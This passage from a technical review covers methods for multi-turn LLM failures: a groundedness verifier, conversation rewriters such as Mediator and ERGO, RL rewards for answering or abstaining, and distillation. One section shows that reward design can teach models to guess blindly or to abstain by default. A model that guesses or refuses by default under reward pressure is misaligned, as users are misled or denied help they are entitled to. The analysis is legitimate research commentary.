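The verifier can determine exactly whether all the recorded supports of a recorded claim are in good standing. But a user wants to know whether the reply itself rests on what people said. To answer that, the software also has to interpret language when it builds the map and again when it links the reply to a record, and the proofs cover neither step.

He and colleagues state openly that their formal check relies on a second condition, that the record linked to a reply makes the same claim as the reply. Suppose the engineers have ruled out the cache as the cause of the login failures, and the model replies, "Restart the cache, and people will be able to log in again." If the software links this reply to Bob's observation that the cache is refusing connections, the walk succeeds and the program accepts the reply. The software should have linked it to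 the abandoned hypothesis, which the reply never mentions. A reply with several claims needs a correct link for each. The verifier made one error on the 50 replies, on a reply about several things at once for which the software found no record.

A correct link doesn't help if the record is unreliable. The walk checks a claim's status but not who made it. When Llama3.1-8B-Instruct invented a chocolate croissant with 250 calories, an Interpreter could have recorded this as an observation. Any later reply that relied on that claim would then have counted as grounded until someone objected. The map stores the speaker, so a stricter rule could require the user to confirm anything the model introduces.

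Objections cause the opposite problem. "Are you sure?" is a Question, so it correctly leaves the answer standing. But the rules for Revise require only that a speaker explicitly contradict a claim, and the speaker needs no evidence or authority. If a user tells the model that its correct answer is wrong, the program can mark the answer as abandoned and reject it from then on. A developer who used the verifier this way could enforce an unwarranted change.

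Unstated assumptions are the most serious gap for tasks that users explain piece by piece. He and colleagues cite Laban and colleagues' 39% loss as a reason for their work, but in those conversations the user mostly adds details and takes nothing back. In the house-resale conversation, the early answer of $120,000 rests on two recorded facts, the price and the rise in value, and on the unstated assumption that Josh had no other costs. If the Interpreter records the repairs as a new observation, neither fact changes, so the program would still accept $120,000 as grounded even though the repairs make that profit wrong.

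If the Interpreter had recorded "no other costs" as an assumption, the program could have withdrawn it when repairs came up. The paper's example of a team choosing software shows how well this can work when people state their assumptions. The team bases its decision partly on the assumption that a plan for long-running documents is unconfirmed, so confirming the plan flags the decision for review. In the house-resale conversation, though, the Interpreter would have to identify the assumption before anyone mentioned repairs, which the model that answered too early failed to do.

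## Rewriting the conversation and training on checkable rewards

A groundedness check can stop a reply that rests on a withdrawn claim, but it can't supply a better one. Other methods try to make models succeed more often, either by rewriting the conversation before the model answers or by training the model. Papers on these methods tend to treat a higher success rate as greater trustworthiness, but it is a separate question whether users can tell the good answers from the bad. If p is the success rate and d is the share of failures that the user notices, the share of runs that end in an unnoticed failure is

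(1 − p) × (1 − d)

Suppose a method raises p from 50% to 70% but makes failures harder to spot, so d falls from 80% to 50%. Unnoticed failures then rise from 10% of runs to 15%, even though the model succeeds more often.

### Restating what the user has said

The simplest remedy is to repeat the user's earlier requests, which Laban and colleagues tested in two ways. In SNOWBALL, every user message contains the new shard and all the previous ones. In RECAP, a closing message tells the model its earlier answers were wrong and lists every shard again. Both methods leave the model's own replies in the history.

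Liu and colleagues' Mediator, designed to close the gap between what users mean and what models understand, keeps those replies from the model that answers. A second model reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. The second model follows a short list of rules, such as taking all figures from the user's messages and putting the question last. Another model derived these rules by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks, using five tasks of each kind that the researchers left out of the test.

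Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, rewrite the conversation only when the model becomes less certain. They measure uncertainty by the average *entropy* of a reply:

H = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_v P_i(v) log P_i(v)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and P_i(v) is the probability the model gave to token v at position i. H is zero if the model put all the probability on one token at every position. When H rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers the prompt, and the conversation continues from that answer.

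| Method | Model | SHARDED | With the method | FULL | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOWBALL | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 | 31% |
| SNOWBALL | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
| RECAP | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 44% |
| RECAP | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
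| Mediator | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |
| ERGO | GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 85% |
| ERGO | GPT-4o | 51.4 | 74.1 | 82.8 | 72% |

The ERGO rows include captions as well as the four pass-or-fail tasks, which lowers all the scores in those rows. Khalid and colleagues use the name FULL for what Laban and colleagues call CONCAT, so the table takes the FULL scores from the original study. GPT-5.2's FULL score (printed as 92.7) and GPT-4o's score with ERGO (printed as 75.6) are averages of the published task scores, because the printed averages don't match those scores.

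Laban and colleagues consider RECAP unrealistic because an assistant can't know which message will be the last. RECAP also depends on the grader, because the simulated conversation ends once an answer is graded correct, so every answer before the final message must have been wrong. An assistant that assumed this in real conversations would treat its correct answers as wrong too.

SNOWBALL needs no such knowledge, but it recovers less. It also suits only conversations about a single task. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when each turn is a separate task, repeating the old requests leads models to answer them again.

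### How much of the gain comes from the rewrite?

The Mediator worked best on tool calls, where GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.5 to 85.7, close to its FULL score of 93.7. On database queries, the model reached only 65.3, compared with 92.5 for FULL. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only 1 point, and a memory system called Mem0 raised it by 3, so how the conversation is rewritten seems to matter a good deal.

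How much rewriting helps also depends on the quality of the model that does it. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a helper model rewrite sharded math conversations for Qwen3-8B, which scored 65.9 without help and 90.2 with complete instructions. A smaller helper, Qwen3-4B, raised the score to 68.0, while a second copy of Qwen3-8B raised it to 79.6.

Some of the Mediator's rules may fit the simulated user better than they fit real users. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. That is always true in the simulation, but a real user who moves on without comment may be satisfied.

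ERGO's gains are the largest in the table, but its resets can't explain all of them. GPT-4o triggered one reset per 51 shards, and tasks have about six shards each, so there were about 12 resets per 100 conversations. Even if every reset had turned a certain failure into a success, the average would have risen by only 12 points, but the reported gain is 23. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 27.5 points is also too large to explain this way, since at most 21% of its conversations had a reset. Khalid and colleagues took their SHARDED scores from the original study instead of rerunning that condition, so a difference in set-up probably accounts for much of the gain.

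Their comparison of different reset rules is better evidence, because it used one model, Llama3.1-8B, under the same conditions. On tool calls, resets triggered by entropy added 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a reset every five shards and 4.5 for random resets. On database queries, entropy-triggered resets added 40 points and regular resets added 26, but the entropy rule also reset more than twice as often. With only 50 tasks of each kind, a gap of 4 points is two tasks.

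A jump in entropy could also warn the user, but entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, not whether its answer is right. A model that assumes Josh had no other costs may state a profit of $120,000 with low entropy, so the user would get no warning.

### Shortening the history

MT-OSC condenses the conversation as it goes. Llama-3.3-70B, guided by worked examples, merges four turns into one short user message and one short reply, working in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. A word-counting rule leaves the history unchanged if the model's replies keep repeating the same terms and the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens, since condensing might lose something important.

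Condensing clearly saves tokens, shrinking the average history in sharded math conversations from 1,260 tokens to 354. The evidence that it raises the success rate is weak. Scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points, but the change in performance over all ten datasets was not statistically significant. The score for database queries rose by 2.5 points although the average history hardly changed (105 tokens before, 104 after), so gains of that size may well be chance.

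The distance from FULL is also hard to judge. The main experiments also used Llama-3.3-70B for the conversations, and it scored 77% on sharded database queries before any condensing, compared with 35% in Laban and colleagues' test. The starting points are so different that the FULL scores from Laban and colleagues' study can't serve as a target. Singh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, make a good case that MT-OSC can cut costs without much harm.

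### A rewrite that the user can read

In the house-resale conversation, a good rewrite would be "Josh bought a house for $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs. The repairs raised the value of the house by 150%. What was his profit?" Suppose the rewriting model misreads the last detail and writes that the $130,000 Josh had spent grew by 150%. The assistant then calculates a profit of $195,000, which is correct for the rewritten request. An LLM judge that compares the answer with that request will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the rewrite.

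The Mediator makes such errors hard to notice because it is instructed to write the request "exactly as if it came directly from the User", and the software passes the result straight to the assistant. ERGO and MT-OSC also replace the conversation without asking the user to approve the new version. Developers who use any of these methods should at least keep the original messages, so that someone can trace a bad answer to a bad rewrite.

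How often the Mediator gets the request wrong is unknown, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If a correct rewrite works as well as the original instruction and a wrong one always fails, then

share of wrong rewrites = 1 − (score with the Mediator / FULL score)

This gives 15% for GPT-4o-mini, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for DeepSeek. On database queries alone, GPT-4o-mini's figure is 29%. The true shares would be higher if wrong rewrites sometimes lead to correct answers, and lower if the assistant fails more often on correct rewrites than on the original instructions.

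Showing the request to the user would turn this weakness into an advantage. Most users could see that "the $130,000 grew by 150%" is not what they meant, even if they couldn't check the calculation that follows. Once they approve the request, a program or another person can use it as a specification for judging the result. Similarly, Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to consolidate everything so far, then paste its summary into a new conversation, which gives them a chance to read it first.

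People may approve a long request without reading it carefully, and confirming every small change would be tiresome. Asking for approval would make most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. Even after approval, the model may carry out a request incorrectly.

### Rewarding answers and abstentions

Training can change what the model does at each turn, so nobody has to rewrite the conversation. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, software gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewards are called *verifiable* when a program can calculate them, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running tests on code. The term describes the training tasks, and the trained model's answers to users' new questions come without such a check.

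Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, reward a model for answering correctly and for abstaining when it lacks information. In most training conversations, the user eventually reveals every shard, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the correct answer. The others stop before the user has revealed every shard, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Otherwise, the model earns 0 points.

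Early in training, a model would rarely solve a problem spread over a long conversation, so it would have few rewards to learn from. Training therefore starts with complete problems in a single message, and the average reward at this stage serves as a baseline. The software then splits problems into two shards and adds another whenever the average reward reaches 80% of that baseline. After five shards, it chooses the number of shards at random for each batch.

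The researchers trained three small models on 1,000 math problems and 1,000 programming problems. Their main score is the SHARDED result divided by the CONCAT result, so it measures how much a model keeps in conversation. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 58.8% to 71.9%. The accuracy behind it rose less, as these averages over math, code, database queries and tool calls show:

| Model | CONCAT before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED after | Abstains when information is missing, before | After |
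|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 23.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9 | 50.6 | 60.6 | 33.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 41.1 | 58.8 | 30.5% | 67.6% |

The training recovered between 28% and 50% of the score lost between CONCAT and SHARDED, without lowering the average CONCAT scores. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 46.1 to 63.2 on database queries, but only from 48.5 to 52.3 on tool calls. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies slightly lowered its average SHARDED score.

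Only the gain in abstention helps users verify an answer, because they know not to rely on a reply when the model abstains for lack of information. But even the best of the three models failed to abstain in more than a quarter of the incomplete conversations. The reward also gives "Abstain" the same point whether or not the model identifies what is missing. A question such as "Did Josh have any other costs?" would be much more useful than a bare "Abstain" to someone who doesn't realize that the repairs matter.

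### Why models learn to guess or refuse

Consider a model that solves 60% of complete problems but can't tell whether a problem is complete. The table gives the points it would earn in 100 training conversations under three policies:

| Incomplete conversations | Always answers | Always abstains | Abstains only when information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 54 | 10 | 64 |
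| 50 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

If only correct answers are rewarded, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than saying that information is missing. If abstaining is also rewarded when information is missing, and half the conversations are incomplete, a model that always abstains scores higher than one that always answers. Abstaining only when information is missing would score higher still, but it is harder to learn than abstaining every time.

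For a model that can't tell the difference, abstaining becomes the better policy when the share of incomplete conversations, m, exceeds

m = p / (1 + p)

where p is its success rate on complete problems. With p = 60%, this is 37.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had an average SHARDED score of about 35% before training, it is 26%. The published results for that model fit this quite well:

| m | SHARDED as a share of CONCAT | Abstains when information is missing |
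|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0 | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 0.4 | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With no reward for abstention, the model abstained less often than before training. Its score in conversation still improved, probably because it had practised combining details from several messages. At m = 0.5, the model abstained most often, in 93% of incomplete conversations, but it was the worst of these models overall because it kept barely a quarter of its CONCAT score.

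Increasing the number of shards gradually also helped. Without this, Qwen3-1.7B kept 63.2% of its CONCAT score instead of 71.9%. When the model had to match its single-message reward before moving to the next stage, it took more than 1,000 steps to reach the last stage, compared with 90 under the usual 80% rule, and kept only 65.6% of its CONCAT score.

A threshold of 60% gave the worst result, 40.9%. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that at this threshold the model moves on too fast to learn anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that skips the gradual stages moves on even faster and still does much better. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

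### Learning to answer as if the request were complete

Lin and colleagues train a model to give the same final answer to a scattered request as it would to a complete one. Their method, *canonical-context distillation*, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final answer. The teacher, which doesn't change during training, receives the original instruction in one message. For every token of the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens:

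loss = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. The loss is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a very low probability under the teacher. Suppose the answer so far is "Josh's profit is", and treat each amount as one token. If the student's probabilities are 60% for $120,000 and 40% for $70,000, and the teacher's are 5% and 95%, the loss is about 1.1. Training then raises the student's probability for $70,000.

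The comparison covers only the final answer because, at earlier turns, the teacher would know details the user hadn't yet revealed to the student. Copying the teacher at those turns would train the student to guess.

Chen and colleagues' training, which also taught models to match their own single-message answers, closed most of the gap on math. Lin and colleagues tested whether such training helps with other tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 math conversations, adjusting only about 0.5% as many parameters as the model contains, and scored the last reply in each test conversation. For comparison, they also gave the model ordinary training on final answers to the same conversations:

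| Task | FULL before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED, ordinary training | SHARDED, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 90.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Code | 70.4 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 49.4 |
| Tool calls | 97.0 | 58.0 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 88.0 | 54.3 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Captions | 38.3 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

The FULL score for math stayed at 90.2, so distillation closed about two thirds of the gap without harming performance on complete instructions. Although the model was trained only on math, it also improved on other tasks. But ordinary training did just as well on tool calls and nearly as well on database queries, so the comparison with the teacher seems to matter mainly for math, code and captions. The gain on summaries was too small to distinguish from chance.

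Results also varied between models. Qwen3-4B gained only 1.7 points on math, which it was trained on, but 35 points on tool calls. On harder competition problems, Qwen3-8B's SHARDED score rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, while its FULL score stayed at 20.0%.

The trained model was much less likely to repeat a wrong answer from its history. The original Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when it was given a complete problem followed by an earlier reply with a wrong answer. After distillation, it scored 89.3% on the same test. It could still use its earlier replies when necessary. When it had to invent a number early in the conversation and add it to the final answer, it was as accurate as without this extra step. This test covers only one simple use of an earlier reply, and editing a draft is much more demanding.

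On math, replacing the earlier replies with neutral text raised the untrained model's score to 80.6, almost as high as distillation did. Training has the advantage of leaving the replies in place, which matters for tasks like programming, where the "Acknowledged" experiment made results worse.

Lin and colleagues don't train the model to ask questions or abstain, so someone who reads only the third reply in the house-resale conversation could still conclude that the profit is $120,000. The method also can't correct the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misreads the 150%, the student learns that misreading and repeats it more consistently. Distillation makes the model succeed more often, but its successes are no easier to verify, because the user sees neither a restated request nor any sign of doubt.

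It is uncertain whether the method would help models that write out their reasoning first, because both training studies switched this feature off in their Qwen3 models. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that a related technique lowered the accuracy of five reasoning models on competition math by up to 17% in relative terms. Their teacher had extra information, such as a solution to the problem. Lin and colleagues' teacher has the same information as the student in a cleaner form, so the damage might be smaller, but this would need testing.

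### Tasks without an automatic check

Nearly all these results come from tasks that a program can grade. A user who wants help with a cover letter may care about its tone, and no program can tell whether the tone is right. Laban and colleagues didn't test creative writing, so it isn't certain how much worse models do at it when a user gives the request in pieces.

The evidence on open-ended conversations is thin and not very encouraging. MT-OSC's tests include three kinds, in which an LLM judge rates replies out of 10. The rating fell from 8.61 to 7.90 for conversations that expand on a topic and from 5.39 to 5.35 for those that refine earlier content. It stayed at 8.47 for follow-up questions, but there the method left the histories unchanged. Huang and colleagues' filter for earlier replies kept quality about the same on real conversations.

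Captions and summaries lie in between, because their automatic scores only approximate a reader's judgment. Liu and colleagues left both out of their test of the Mediator. ERGO raised GPT-4.1's caption score only from 28.6 to 31.0, far below the model's CONCAT score of 54.4, and slightly lowered Llama3.1-8B's. Distillation raised Qwen3-8B's caption score by 5.6 points, which is the best sign so far that improvements learned from math can carry over to writing, but the higher score doesn't show that people would prefer the new captions.

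These methods may also work less well on open-ended tasks. The abstention reward requires a clear line between requests a model can fulfil and requests it can't. A cover letter has no such line, since a model can write one from a single sentence and improve it with every detail the user adds. Rewriting from the user's messages alone can also leave out text the user refers to. If the user says "Keep the second paragraph, but make the ending warmer", the most important text is in the model's earlier reply, which the Mediator's rules require it to ignore.

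A fair test would be to show people the final drafts from conversations with and without each method, in random order, and ask which they prefer. The people who made the requests would be the best judges, because only they know what they wanted.
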